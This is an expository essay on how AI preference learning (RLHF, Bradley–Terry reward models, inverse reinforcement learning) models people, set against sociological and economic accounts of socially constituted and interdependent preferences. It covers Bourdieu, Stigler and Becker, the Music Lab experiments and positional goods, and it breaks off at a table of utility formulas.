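# Preference learning when human preferences are socially constituted

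## How preference learning models a person

Preference learning is a family of AI methods that infer what people want from their comparisons, ratings or behaviour, and use the result to steer a machine. Developers use it when nobody can write the goal down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot scrambling an egg. The task is very hard to state as a formula over the robot's sensors, but anyone can see whether it went well. Value learning, a more ambitious form, aims to learn what people care about in general.

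Any preference learning method needs a model of the person making the comparisons. The usual model is a simple one in which the person has a private scale of better and worse, and each answer is a slightly noisy reading of it. Sociologists, economists and philosophers have long described people as wanting things because of what their neighbours own, who is watching, what job they are doing or which group they belong to. How much of preference learning still holds if they are right depends on where its methods rely on the simple model, and what they use it for.

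A preference is an attitude or disposition that ranks one option above another. A utility function represents a person's preferences numerically, with higher numbers for options the person prefers more. Developers train a reward model on human comparisons to score an AI's outputs, then use it to train the AI or to select among its outputs. Early work makes it easy to read a reward model as an estimate of somebody's utility function. Christiano and colleagues, for example, define preferences as "generated by" a reward function when the person prefers whichever option has the higher total reward.

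### From comparisons to a trained model

The dominant method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to get a higher score. In Christiano and colleagues' version, contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots or Atari games and picked the better clip in each pair. One neural network learned a reward from their picks while another learned to earn that reward. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

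*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) sets out the version of preference learning for language models that later work treats as standard. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as raters, the people whose judgements become training data, and then followed three steps.

1. Raters wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained its model GPT-3 to imitate them. This used about 13,000 prompts.
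2. For another 33,000 prompts, raters ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons. The team trained a reward model to predict which answer in each pair the raters would prefer.
3. On 31,000 further prompts the language model wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to score higher. A penalty held it close to the model from the first step, because a language model that drifts far enough will find text that scores well and reads badly.

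Raters preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. But the third step uses no human labels. The reward model stands in for the raters on every new prompt, so the language model learns to pursue any mistake the reward model makes about them.

Newer methods have changed parts of this process. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes preference learning as one of several stages in training a current model. This stage shapes style and other qualities that are hard to measure, while for problems with checkable answers, developers reward correctness directly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes systems in which another AI makes the comparisons. It also describes direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on the comparisons without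 a separate reward model but keeps the same formula for how a preference produces a choice.

### The Bradley–Terry model

That formula comes from the statisticians Bradley and Terry, who published it in 1952. Give each answer a positive strength, and suppose that A beats B with a probability equal to A's share of their combined strength. Now write each strength as e raised to the power of a score r. The probability becomes

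P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic curve. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, predicting who wins from the difference between two players' points. Predictions depend only on the gap, so adding ten to every score changes none of them. Two excellent answers can therefore have the same gap as two dreadful ones.

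To fit the scores, the training procedure looks for the values that make the observed choices as probable as possible. For each comparison it computes

loss = −log σ(r(chosen answer) − r(rejected answer))

and it adjusts the reward model to bring the average down. The loss is near zero when the model already scored the chosen answer far above the other, and large when the model was confident and wrong. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the whole exercise as logistic regression on reward differences, and the Bradley–Terry model itself as a "local approximation to a complex feedback process".

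Suppose answer A beats answer B in 73 of 100 comparisons, and let d be A's score minus B's. The total loss is −73 log σ(d) − 27 log σ(−d). It is smallest when the predicted probability that A wins equals the observed share, σ(d) = 0.73, so d = ln(73/27), or about 0.99. A larger gap would fit the 73 wins better but the 27 losses much worse. At d = 3 the average loss is 0.86, compared with 0.58 at the best fit and 0.69 when the scores are equal.

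The fitted gap is therefore about 1, but at least three different situations could produce it. The comparisons might come from 100 people who answered once each and who all waver, with a 73% chance of picking A on any given day. Or 73 people might always pick A and 27 never pick it, so that nobody has the mild preference for A that the gap seems to indicate. Or everyone might pick A when alone and B when a colleague is watching, and 73 of the comparisons happened to take place in private. Asking the same people again would separate the first case from the second, and recording who was in the room would reveal the third. The third case is an example of hidden context, which is a circumstance that affects the answer but goes unrecorded. A dataset that holds only the winner of each comparison cannot distinguish the three cases.

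If the model learns to produce A in the third step of training, the waverers are all mildly pleased, but the 27 firm opponents get what they reject every time. In the last case, the right answer depends on where the user is.

Raters often disagree. In Ouyang and colleagues' study, they agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If every pair of answers divided the raters in the same proportion, that rate would mean roughly 84% chose one answer and 16% the other. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier project on summaries, the researchers agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest comparisons, about 80% of the easiest, and about 95% of those they had discussed together. The comparisons they discussed may have differed in other ways, so the figures don't prove that discussion produced the agreement. Still, the result would be odd if disagreement were only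 noise in how people read a private scale.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning uses a record of what a person did, rather than comparisons, to infer a reward that would make those actions sensible. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the method and its close counterpart in economics, dynamic discrete choice.

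One widely used version can be applied to taxi drivers' routes. It starts with a guess at how much drivers care about each feature of a road, such as its length or traffic. It then computes the routes that drivers with those concerns would tend to take, adds up each feature along them, and compares the totals with those from recorded trips. If the recorded trips include more traffic than the computed routes, it lowers the estimate of how much drivers care about avoiding traffic. It repeats these steps until the totals match. On taxi trips in Pittsburgh, this approach correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes that the researchers had held back for testing. A larger application used 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of route recommendations by 16 to 24%.

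All of this assumes that the drivers choose well by their own standards. Even if they do, many different rewards fit the same behaviour. For example, adding a suitably discounted bonus for arriving at each place and subtracting the same bonus for leaving it doesn't change the best routes. Rawat and Rust show that such rewards, though indistinguishable in the data, can predict different behaviour when the surroundings change. The analyst's choice of reward could therefore affect which routes the model predicts after the city closes a bridge.

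The formula for the drivers' choices extends the Bradley–Terry formula to more than two options. Machine learning researchers usually model its randomness as a tendency to vary one's actions. Economists attribute it to things the driver could see and the observer could not, so in their view the choice only looks random to the observer.

### An inheritance from economics

The idea that choices reveal a scale of preference predates machine learning. Rawat traces it to revealed preference theory, which the economist Paul Samuelson began in 1938 with a condition on shoppers' choices. If someone buys one basket of goods when they could have afforded a second, they should not buy the second when they can still afford the first. Houthakker extended the condition to chains of purchases in 1950. In 1967 Afriat proved that a finite record of purchases fits some well-behaved utility function if and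 only if it contains no contradictions of this kind, and in 1982 Varian set out procedures for testing real data. McFadden's work on random choice in the 1970s supplied the logistic formula. These ideas then passed through the economics of sequential choice and inverse reinforcement learning to the training of language models.

Afriat's theorem shows that a consistent shopper buys as if maximising a utility function, but not whether the shopper had any such scale in mind before the trip. The theory also concerns one person spending their own money on things they will take home, whereas raters work for pay, follow instructions and judge answers to somebody else's question. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, told their raters to infer what the writer of the prompt had intended. The Bradley–Terry model also makes stronger assumptions than Samuelson's successors did. As Rawat points out, it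 requires every option to have a score and the choice probabilities to be consistent along a chain of comparisons, while the older theory requires only that choices not contradict one another.

### What the methods take for granted

Preference learning usually makes five assumptions about the person behind the data:

1. The preference exists before anyone asks about it.
2. It belongs to one individual.
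3. It does not depend on what other people have, choose or want.
4. It holds across settings.
5. The person reports it sincerely.

The mathematics doesn't strictly need any of them, since the training procedure will return scores for any set of winners and losers. The Bradley–Terry fit does need a single number for each answer to a given prompt, choices that depend only on the differences between those numbers, and comparisons that count as separate pieces of evidence.

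A single set of scores cannot represent every pattern of preferences, even when each rater is consistent. If one rater ranks three answers A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then two out of three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A, so the best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split where the actual split is two to one. Rawat argues more generally that pooling different people's comparisons applies a rule for combining them, which the designer may never have chosen deliberately, rather than uncovering a neutral human preference.

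Some of the mathematics is convenient but not necessary. Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only has to put the answers in the right order, so an ordinary classifier can replace the Bradley–Terry model. Other methods that Rawat surveys treat training as a game between two models. They also drop the requirement of a consistent order, so they can handle cycles like the one above.

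The five assumptions about the person are more familiar simplifications, made for convenience. A designer could fit a separate model for each rater, or give the reward model the setting and other people's choices along with the prompt, but this requires more data, which someone must have recorded. The assumption that raters answer sincerely is harder to relax. Christiano and colleagues allowed for a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, which accounts for occasional mistakes but not for many raters slanting their answers in the same direction.

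The assumptions become necessary when someone reads the score as what a person wants and trains a machine to maximise it for that person's benefit. An engineer may reply that the score is only meant to be a useful predictor, and there is decent evidence that it is one. Ouyang and colleagues divided their raters into five groups and trained reward models on four at a time. The models predicted the left-out group's choices 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for raters whose data was used in training. Lambert calls the Bradley–Terry form a useful approximation that often works well. But the left-out raters were contractors on the same project, doing the same task under the same instructions. Their results show that the scores carry over to similar people in a similar position, but don't show what any of them would want at home.

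### How alignment research treats values

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, examined whether researchers who write about aligning AI with human values distinguish between the two readings. They started with four heavily cited papers, including the two by Christiano's and Ouyang's teams, and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They discarded those that mention value alignment only in passing, which left 94. Two of the study's authors read each paper and answered 13 questions about it, including whether it defines value, whether it treats values as preferences or as principles, and whether it uses utility maximisation.

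They found that 79% of the papers neither define nor describe what they mean by values. Preferences stand in for values in 82% of the papers, while 9% start from principles. About 87% use utility maximisation, explicitly or implicitly. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, criticises this outlook as "preferentist".

Some of the figures are more reliable than others. The readers agreed about 85% of the time on whether a paper is about preferences or principles, and 84% on utility maximisation, but only 75% on whether it defines value. They agreed 51% of the time on whether a paper treats values as fixed or changing, so the finding that 53% treat them as fixed deserves little weight. Smart and colleagues report overall agreement of around 85%, but the rates they list for each question average closer to 70%. The sample also leans towards preferences, because all four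 starting papers are about training assistants or agents on human feedback, and papers that cite them will naturally discuss preferences often. Smart and colleagues say the utility figure is unsurprising for that reason. The review is best read as a description of the research that grew up around this one method, which also shaped the chatbots people use.

Another result is that 91% of the papers do not specify whose values they refer to. Ouyang and colleagues were more careful than most, writing that their procedure aligns the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, "mostly our labelers and researchers".

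## What it means for a preference to be socially constituted

Knowing whose preferences a model follows doesn't tell us what kind of thing those preferences are. People who call preferences "social" may be making any of four claims, and they often treat evidence for one as evidence for the others.

1. Society caused the preference. Someone likes spicy food because they grew up eating it.
2. The preference is about other people. Someone wants to earn more than their colleagues.
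3. The expression of the preference depends on an audience. Someone raises a hand for a motion because the whole meeting can see.
4. The preference cannot be described, or would not exist, without a social practice, role or group. Someone wants to be a fair judge.

A simple way to tell these claims apart is to take the social setting away and ask what is left.

### Taking the setting away

A person who likes spicy food would still like it if they lived alone on an island with a good supply of chillies. A different childhood would probably have given them different tastes, but that is a fact about their history, and we can describe the taste itself by mentioning only the food and the person who eats it.

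The employee's wish to earn more than their colleagues, by contrast, is an interdependent preference, one that depends on what other people have, choose or want. Without colleagues, the employee may still want money for what it buys, but there would be nobody for them to want to earn more than.

If the vote is held by secret ballot, there is no audience. The person can then express a private preference, meaning what they would choose or say with no audience and no social penalty, and this may differ from the preference they show by raising a hand. But even a secret vote depends on the motion, the meeting and the rule that a majority binds everyone, since without them there would be nothing to vote for. So a single act can illustrate more than one of the claims.

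A judge's wish to be fair makes sense only if there are courts, or once were. The judge can have this wish while alone in chambers, and a retired judge living alone on an island could still hope to have been fair. But if there had never been courts, parties or law, it would be hard to say what the judge wanted. Some general liking for even-handedness might remain, enough for dividing a cake, but it wouldn't include hearing both sides or ignoring a fact because nobody introduced it as evidence.

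A socially constituted preference is one whose content or existence cannot be specified without referring to a social practice, role, group or relation. The judge's preference qualifies. The employee's does too, because "colleague" is a social relation. The taste for chillies doesn't, no matter how social its origins are. A driver's preference for the emptier of two roads doesn't qualify either, because although it depends on what other drivers choose, the driver could state it in cars per mile.

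These differences matter for preference learning because the claims challenge different assumptions. A taste that society merely caused can satisfy all five of the usual assumptions about the person who supplied the data. The most familiar finding of sociology, that tastes vary with upbringing, is therefore the least serious problem for a reward model. The employee's preference violates the assumption of independence from other people, and the raised hand violates the assumption of sincerity. The judge prefers to give a friend's interests no extra weight when she is on the bench, but prefers to give them extra weight at home, so a single score for "favours a friend" would be wrong in one of those settings.

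An economist can repair this by treating "favours a friend in court" and "favours a friend at home" as separate options. The same approach works for Amartya Sen's example of a polite guest who won't take the last apple. A utility function can still represent the judge's preferences, but the description of what the judge wants now includes the role.

### Bourdieu on taste and class

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu gave the best-known account of how society shapes people's tastes. He used the term habitus for the lasting dispositions that people acquire from the conditions they grow up in. These dispositions guide what people notice, enjoy and do, mostly without deliberation. A child whose parents talk about paintings learns to look at brushwork and later feels that enjoying it is natural. A child from a household short of money may learn to value filling food and durable furniture,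 and may still prefer them as an adult with enough money.

Bourdieu's evidence in *Distinction* (1984) came largely from surveys in 1960s France. They covered tastes in music, singers, books and furniture, and views on which subjects would make a beautiful photograph. He compared the answers by class and education. Bach's *Well-Tempered Clavier* appealed mostly to highly educated groups, and *The Blue Danube* appealed much more to manual workers. People with more schooling were more likely to say that tree bark or cabbages could make a beautiful picture, while those with less tended to choose a sunset or a first communion.

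In *Cultural capital today*, which assesses Bourdieu's theory on Danish data, Prieur, Rosenlund and Skjott-Larsen explain that he classified people by both their total capital and its mix. Economic capital is wealth and income. Cultural capital is the knowledge, manners and qualifications that bring social advantage. A factory owner and a professor may both have plenty of capital, but in different mixes, and may dislike each other's taste in home decor.

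The surveys support the causal claim, but not conclusively. They compare different people at roughly one time, so the patterns could partly reflect current income, or what respondents thought an educated interviewer would admire. Bourdieu also compared knowledge of composers by both class of origin and education, which helps separate the influence of home from that of school. The surveys cover only one country, half a century ago.

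Bourdieu's theory also includes a claim about constitution, which is that people classify themselves when they classify things. A diner who calls a restaurant vulgar also reveals something about their own background. On the island, a love of Bach would survive, but it would no longer be a refined taste, because refinement requires other people with different tastes.

### Preferences as the output of a pattern

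For Bourdieu, a taste is a settled part of the person once it has formed. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), a team based mainly at Google DeepMind, propose a theory that does not start from stored preference rankings. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* models a person as something like a large language model trained on the surrounding culture, who acts by predicting what comes next.

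In their example, Alice sees an apple and a banana on a table. The sight reminds her that she is hungry and likes apples. Her internal network treats the scene and these memories as the start of a passage and continues it, most likely with "Alice eats the apple". That prediction becomes her action. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save the apple, the likely continuation is that she eats the banana. A memory that eating apples is forbidden would probably have a stronger effect, and she would recall it in many more situations.

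In social life, the process often runs through three questions: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?" Leibo and colleagues use these questions to describe how people organise information. They don't think people literally recite them, and practice can make the whole sequence automatic. Approval and disapproval provide further information. When someone remarks that a prime minister behaved badly, the listener learns what people expect of prime ministers, even though the prime minister doesn't hear the remark.

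On this view, people infer their preferences from their past experiences and the norms of their groups, rather than reading them off an internal scale. A woman who thinks "I'm the kind of person who likes rock music" is making such an inference. Even weighing costs and benefits is a learned custom, which economists and managers follow partly because their colleagues would reject work that left it out.

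The fruit example also shows a difficulty, because "Alice likes to eat apples" is supplied as a ready-made memory and works just as a preference would when she chooses. Leibo and colleagues can say that Alice inferred it from earlier experience. But that experience presumably included enjoying the taste of apples, and it isn't obvious that all of that enjoyment came from her culture.

### The case for stable tastes

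The economists Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, took nearly the opposite position. They proposed that tastes "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people". Their reason was partly methodological. A change in taste can explain almost any change in behaviour, so economists who accept that explanation stop looking for others. Stigler and Becker preferred to keep looking for differences in prices and incomes, including implicit prices.

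To do this, they separated what people buy from what they ultimately want. A listener buys concert tickets but wants the appreciation of music, and has to produce it from time and skill. In their model, the listener's utility is U(M, Z), where M is music appreciation and Z is everything else. This function never changes. What changes is the listener's ability to produce M:

M = M(t, S), with today's S = h(past M, E)

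Here t is time spent on music, E is education, and S is a stock of skill that Stigler and Becker call consumption capital. Listening builds skill, which makes each hour of listening more rewarding.

Suppose that appreciation equals hours multiplied by skill, and that an hour of the listener's time is worth $20. For a beginner with a skill of 1, each unit of appreciation costs $20 in time. Ten years later, with a skill of 2, the same person pays $10 per unit and so consumes more. If consumption rises from 5 units to 8, listening time falls from 5 hours to 4. If it rises to 14 units, listening time rises to 7 hours, and friends say that the person has developed a passion for music, even though their utility function has not changed. The full model adds that listening today makes later appreciation cheaper, which gives young people an extra reason to begin.

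Harmful addictions work in the opposite way. Heroin use reduces the user's later capacity for euphoria, so each unit of euphoria takes more heroin. If the user's demand for euphoria falls only slightly as it becomes more expensive, heroin use grows even as euphoria declines. The model makes a testable prediction that a price rise should cut addicts' use of a harmfully addictive good by relatively little, and of a beneficially addictive one by much more.

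Stigler and Becker treated fashion similarly. In their model, people want social distinction, which is the sum of what their surroundings contribute and what they contribute themselves. When other people buy the new style, the contribution from the surroundings falls, so a person with unchanged tastes buys new clothes to make up the loss. Becker (1996), in *Accounting for Tastes*, later modeled social influences as a capital stock, separate from the personal stock built up by past experience.

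This is a strong reply to anyone who infers a new taste from a new choice, but a weaker one to the claim about constitution. Stigler and Becker note that distinction is scarce, so one person's gain generally requires other people's loss. Nobody could want it on the island. Their fixed utility function therefore contains a preference that needs other people, and they deny only that the underlying preference changes. A commentary in Mises Daily, the web magazine of a free-market institute, objects more bluntly that they have defined changes of taste out of existence by renaming every one a change in consumption capital. Stigler and Becker partly accept this point, saying that nobody can prove the thesis directly and that economists should judge it by how useful its explanations are.

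### Which theory is simpler?

Leibo and colleagues argue that their theory is more parsimonious than rational-choice theories, which need both a drive to maximise and a utility function supplied by the modeller. They say pattern completion explains the same behaviour with a single mechanism.

Counting mechanisms makes Leibo and colleagues' theory look simpler than it is. Its single mechanism consists of a network whose settings encode an entire culture, a person's memories, and a choice of which questions the person asks. Somebody has to supply all of this before the theory can predict what Alice will eat, but an economist could describe her taste in fruit with a short utility function. Leibo and colleagues have a good answer to this. An existing language model already provides the culture, whereas economists choose new payoffs for each situation, and small changes in those payoffs can reverse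 the result. This is an advantage where custom matters a great deal, but less of one in a fruit market.

Their argument also requires the two theories to explain the same facts equally well. They defend this by pointing out that a pattern-completer will act like a profit-maximiser when the context includes the goal of maximising profit. But if a mechanism can reproduce the behaviour any rival theory predicts, the rival's successful predictions are not evidence for that mechanism. Consumption capital has a similar problem, since an economist who can't observe the stock can assume whatever amount fits almost any history of choices.

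Two of Leibo and colleagues' examples fit both pattern completion and Stigler and Becker's theory of fixed tastes. In the first, a person moves from rock to electronic music, which Leibo and colleagues say would defeat inverse reinforcement learning because it assumes a fixed reward. It would defeat a simple version, but Stigler and Becker's listener can make the same move with fixed tastes, by spending time with friends who play electronic music and acquiring an ear for it. In the second, many Hadza bow makers in Tanzania explained their designs by saying that this is the Hadza way, and did not know about some of the trade-offs involved. This looks like pattern completion, but it also looks like Stigler and Becker's account of habit, in which people follow custom because gathering information and making a fresh decision isn't worth the effort.

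To decide between the theories, researchers would need cases where precedent and capital predict different choices. They could remind people of one role or another, such as parent or accountant, and then have them choose in private between the same options at the same prices. Because skill takes time to build, a shift in choices within minutes would favour pattern completion. An economist might answer that the reminder changed the price of something hidden, such as self-respect, so both sides would have to say in advance which hidden goods they allow.

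Researchers could also test for foresight. In Stigler and Becker's music model, people practise today partly for the skill they will have tomorrow. Researchers could teach two groups an unfamiliar game and tell only one of them that it will lose access in a month. The model implies that this group will put in less effort from the day of the announcement. If its members instead kept doing whatever the players around them did, precedent would be the better explanation.

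An engineer can build a reward model without settling which theory is right. Comparison data usually records neither the rater's accumulated skill nor the rater's role, so under either theory it leaves out hidden context.

### Socially formed preferences can last

A preference that society made may still be hard for society to change. The best evidence on this comes from the General Social Survey, which interviews American adults. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) analysed answers to 183 questions on attitudes and behaviour from three groups of respondents. Each group answered three times over four years, all between 2006 and 2014.

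They compared two accounts of why answers change. Under active updating, an experience moves a person's view and the view stays moved until something else moves it. Under settled dispositions, which Kiley and Vaisey link to Bourdieu, each person has a baseline from early life, and events push their answers away from it only temporarily. Suppose someone answers 2 and then 4 on a five-point scale. Active updating makes 4 the best guess for the third interview. Settled dispositions make it 3, the average. The statistical model lets the data choose the weights:

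expected third answer = α + β[φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

A φ of 0.5 means that both earlier answers are equally informative, as they would be if people had settled dispositions. As φ approaches 1, only the more recent one matters. β measures how predictable the third answer is overall, and α is a constant.

For 75 of the 183 questions, about 40%, they found no evidence of active updating. Most estimates of φ lay between 0.5 and 0.6. One question asked whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all those changes were temporary, about 129 people would have given the new answer again at the third interview. 147 did, a difference of 18 people, or less than 1% of the sample. No question showed lasting change in more than 5%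 of respondents.

Vaisey and Kiley repeated their test with a different statistical method in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (2021), treating each question in each group as a separate case. A model of settled dispositions fitted better in 71% of the 536 cases and a model of active updating in 16%. The rest were unclear.

"Settled" here means that people tend to return to the same answer, even if their answers vary a good deal in between. The method is biased towards this result, because random errors in answering look just like temporary changes and pull φ towards 0.5.

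Still, the findings fit well with social causes. In 1972 more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later so few did that the survey dropped the question. If most adults keep the views on race and gender that they grew up with, much of a change like this must come from younger generations replacing older ones. A society's views can then change completely even though most of its members hardly change theirs. Stigler and Becker would expect something similar for a different reason, since older people have built up more skill in the old ways and have fewer years to benefit from new ones.

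The exceptions include all six questions about gay rights, which showed active updating during years when leading politicians were changing their positions. Lasting change was also more common in churchgoing and in socialising at bars, where new acquaintances help keep a new habit going. This suggests that some stability comes from the setting. Four years of steady answers from someone who keeps the same friends and the same job don't show what that person would want without them. Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, points to growing evidence from longer surveys that attitudes shift after major life transitions, which a four-year window will often miss. A broader analysis, *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, covers 609 questions from seven surveys in five countries and finds that change within individuals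 is common but usually small.

Comparison data like that used in preference learning can look much less steady. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in features such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session contained 60 comparisons. Six cases came up twice in every session, with the order of the features and the position of the patients shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise them. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks.

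When participants saw the same case repeatedly, they departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time on average, depending on the case. They did so least when nearly every feature favoured the same patient. The researchers also fitted a model to each person's answers in each session. A person's models from two sessions agreed less the further apart the sessions were, though the correlation was weak, at −0.12. The researchers then divided participants by whether their answers and their fitted models were more or less stable than the median. A neural network based on the Bradley–Terry model had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were unstable on both measures than for the 147 who were stable on both.

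Keswani and colleagues argue that the instability isn't just random noise, because it rises with the difficulty of the case. But the Bradley–Terry model predicts the same pattern from noise alone, since a small random change can reverse the choice when two patients have nearly equal scores. The higher error rate is also partly expected, because people who contradict themselves are harder to predict whatever the reason. The growing disagreement between sessions is better evidence that some people changed how they decide. Some came to rely more on the feature they considered most important, which could result from reflection or fatigue.

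Kiley and Vaisey's comparison would help here. If a person's second session predicts the third better than the first does, something has probably changed and stayed changed. If both predict it equally well, the developer should average the sessions, because training on the most recent one alone would mostly add noise.

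## Preferences that depend on what other people have and choose

A person's answers can also change when something changes for someone else. An employee who is content with $60,000 a year may stop being content after learning that a coworker earns $70,000, even though their own job and spending haven't changed. Interdependent preferences take two main forms. People may care about their position relative to a reference group, the people with whom they compare themselves or whose approval they seek, or they may want something more because other people have chosen it. A reward model that ignores other people makes a different error in each case.

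### Position in a reference group

In *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), the American economist Thorstein Veblen argued that people buy many things to show that they can afford them, a habit he named conspicuous consumption. For example, a handmade silver spoon is hardly better for eating soup than a cheap machine-made one. No fixed amount of wealth is ever enough, since the aim is to compare well with others and the standard rises as they catch up.

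James Duesenberry used this idea in his 1949 relative income hypothesis to explain a puzzle about saving. In any one year, richer American families saved a larger share of their income than poorer ones, yet the country as a whole did not save a larger share as it grew richer over the decades. Duesenberry argued that families spend to keep up with the people around them. A family near the bottom spends nearly everything it has to do so, while one near the top has money left over. When all incomes double, everyone keeps the same place in the ranking and so saves the same share as before.

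In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), Fred Hirsch introduced the term "positional goods" for goods whose value to one person depends on how they compare with what others have. A degree makes an applicant stand out until most applicants have one. Hirsch compared the result to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees better.

*Allocating Positional Goods* (2024) distinguishes two reasons why a good's value can depend on who else has it. Jewellery and luxury cars are positional because buyers enjoy comparing themselves with other people. Other goods are positional because capacity is limited, such as priority boarding, which is worth nothing once every passenger has it. In both cases, selling to more people makes the good less valuable to existing buyers. But only the jewellery buyer's preference is socially constituted, since the passenger wants to sit down early and could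 say so without mentioning anyone's rank.

### Giving up income to be ahead

Sara Solnick and David Hemenway tried to measure how common such preferences are in *Is More Always Better?* (1998). They asked 257 students, faculty and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between imaginary worlds. In one, the respondent earns $50,000 a year and other people earn $25,000; in the other, the respondent earns $100,000 and others earn $200,000. Prices are the same in both, so the respondent could buy twice as much in the second world. About half chose the first world.

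In another question, respondents chose between two weeks of holiday when others have one and four weeks when others have eight. Only about a fifth chose the two weeks. Respondents cared most about being ahead of others in attractiveness and in praise from a supervisor.

Suppose a respondent's utility is their own income plus k times their lead over other people. In thousands of dollars, the first world is worth 50 + 25k and the second 100 − 100k. The respondent prefers the first if k is above 0.4, meaning that a dollar of lead is worth more than 40 cents of income to them. The holiday question has the same proportions and therefore the same threshold. If the answers are sincere, more people exceed this threshold for income than for holidays, and a model with a single weight on rank for all goods would not capture this difference.

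Later surveys found a similar pattern. *Mea Culpa*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes one in which a random sample of Swedes treated income and cars as highly positional, in contrast to leisure and car safety. In another, people cared considerably about position for holidays and insurance, but more for houses and cars.

All of these answers concern hypothetical choices. *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* argues that the answers depend on how the researchers built the survey and on what respondents know, and that people's actual choices show an interest in real income rather than rank. General confusion about the format can't easily explain why respondents answered so differently about holidays and income. But respondents might doubt that they could earn half of what everyone else does and still afford a house in a good area, whatever the question stipulates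 about prices. That doubt would affect their answers about income but not about holidays.

### Wanting what others chose

The influence of other people's choices is hard to study in real markets because each market has only one history. Nobody can rerun a year of pop music to see whether the same songs become hits. Salganik, Dodds and Watts got around this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006) by building a music website, Music Lab, that ran several histories at once.

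The site offered 48 songs by unknown bands, and 14,341 people took part in two experiments, most of them recruited from a website for teenagers. Participants picked a song, rated it from one to five stars while listening, and could then download it. The site randomly assigned them to one of two conditions. In the independent condition, they saw only the names of the bands and songs. In the social condition, they also saw how many earlier participants had downloaded each song. The site divided the social group among eight "worlds", each starting with zero downloads and keeping its own count.

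In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, participants in the social condition saw a single column with the most downloaded song at the top, which made popularity much harder to overlook.

Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent condition, and the inequality was greater in the second experiment than in the first. The worlds also had different hits. A song's share of downloads differed more between two worlds than between two random halves of the independent group, and this difference was also larger in the second experiment. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its success in the independent condition. In general, the best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

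Salganik and Watts then tested whether false popularity could become real. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, they inverted the download counts so that the least popular songs seemed the most popular, and showed these counts to 12,207 participants. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, although the very best songs eventually recovered.

These experiments show that choices depend on earlier choices, but a record of downloads isn't enough to tell what the participants wanted. Someone faced with 48 unknown songs may sensibly start with the ones other people kept. Their taste in music could be entirely their own, with the counts affecting only which songs they hear. In the second experiment, popular songs also had the best places on the page. But a teenager may want to know the songs that friends will be talking about, in which case popularity is part of what they want.

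Either way, a reward model trained on such data can mistake an accident for a taste. Suppose that two songs are equally good, and that each new listener picks the first with probability

σ(3 × (first song's share of downloads − second song's share))

where σ is the logistic curve from the Bradley–Terry model. When the shares are equal, so are the songs' chances. But if luck gives the first song 60% of the downloads, the next listener picks it 65% of the time, so its share tends to grow until it settles near 93%. In another world, the second song has the early luck and ends up with 93%. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the later choices would find a gap of about 2.6 in both worlds, in opposite directions, though nobody prefers the sound of either song. More data from the same world would only make the developer more confident. (The 3 is an invented strength of influence. Below 2, early luck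 fades and the shares drift back to even.)

### Putting other people into a utility function

Sobel (2005), in *Interdependent Preferences and Reciprocity*, surveys the ways economists have added other people to a utility function. Many of them are versions of one formula:

uᵢ = xᵢ + Σ λᵢⱼ xⱼ

Here xᵢ is person i's own outcome, usually money, and xⱼ is the outcome of another person j. The sum covers everyone else who matters to i, and λᵢⱼ is the weight that i puts on j's outcome. This weight may depend on whether i or j has more.

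| Weight on the other person's outcome | What it describes |
|---|---|
| Zero | Selfishness |
| Always positive | Altruism |
| Always negative | Spite |
| Positive, and larger when the other person is poorer | Concern for everyone, especially the worse off (Charness and Rabin) |
| Positive when the other person has less, negative when they have more | Dislike of inequality (Fehr and Schmidt) |

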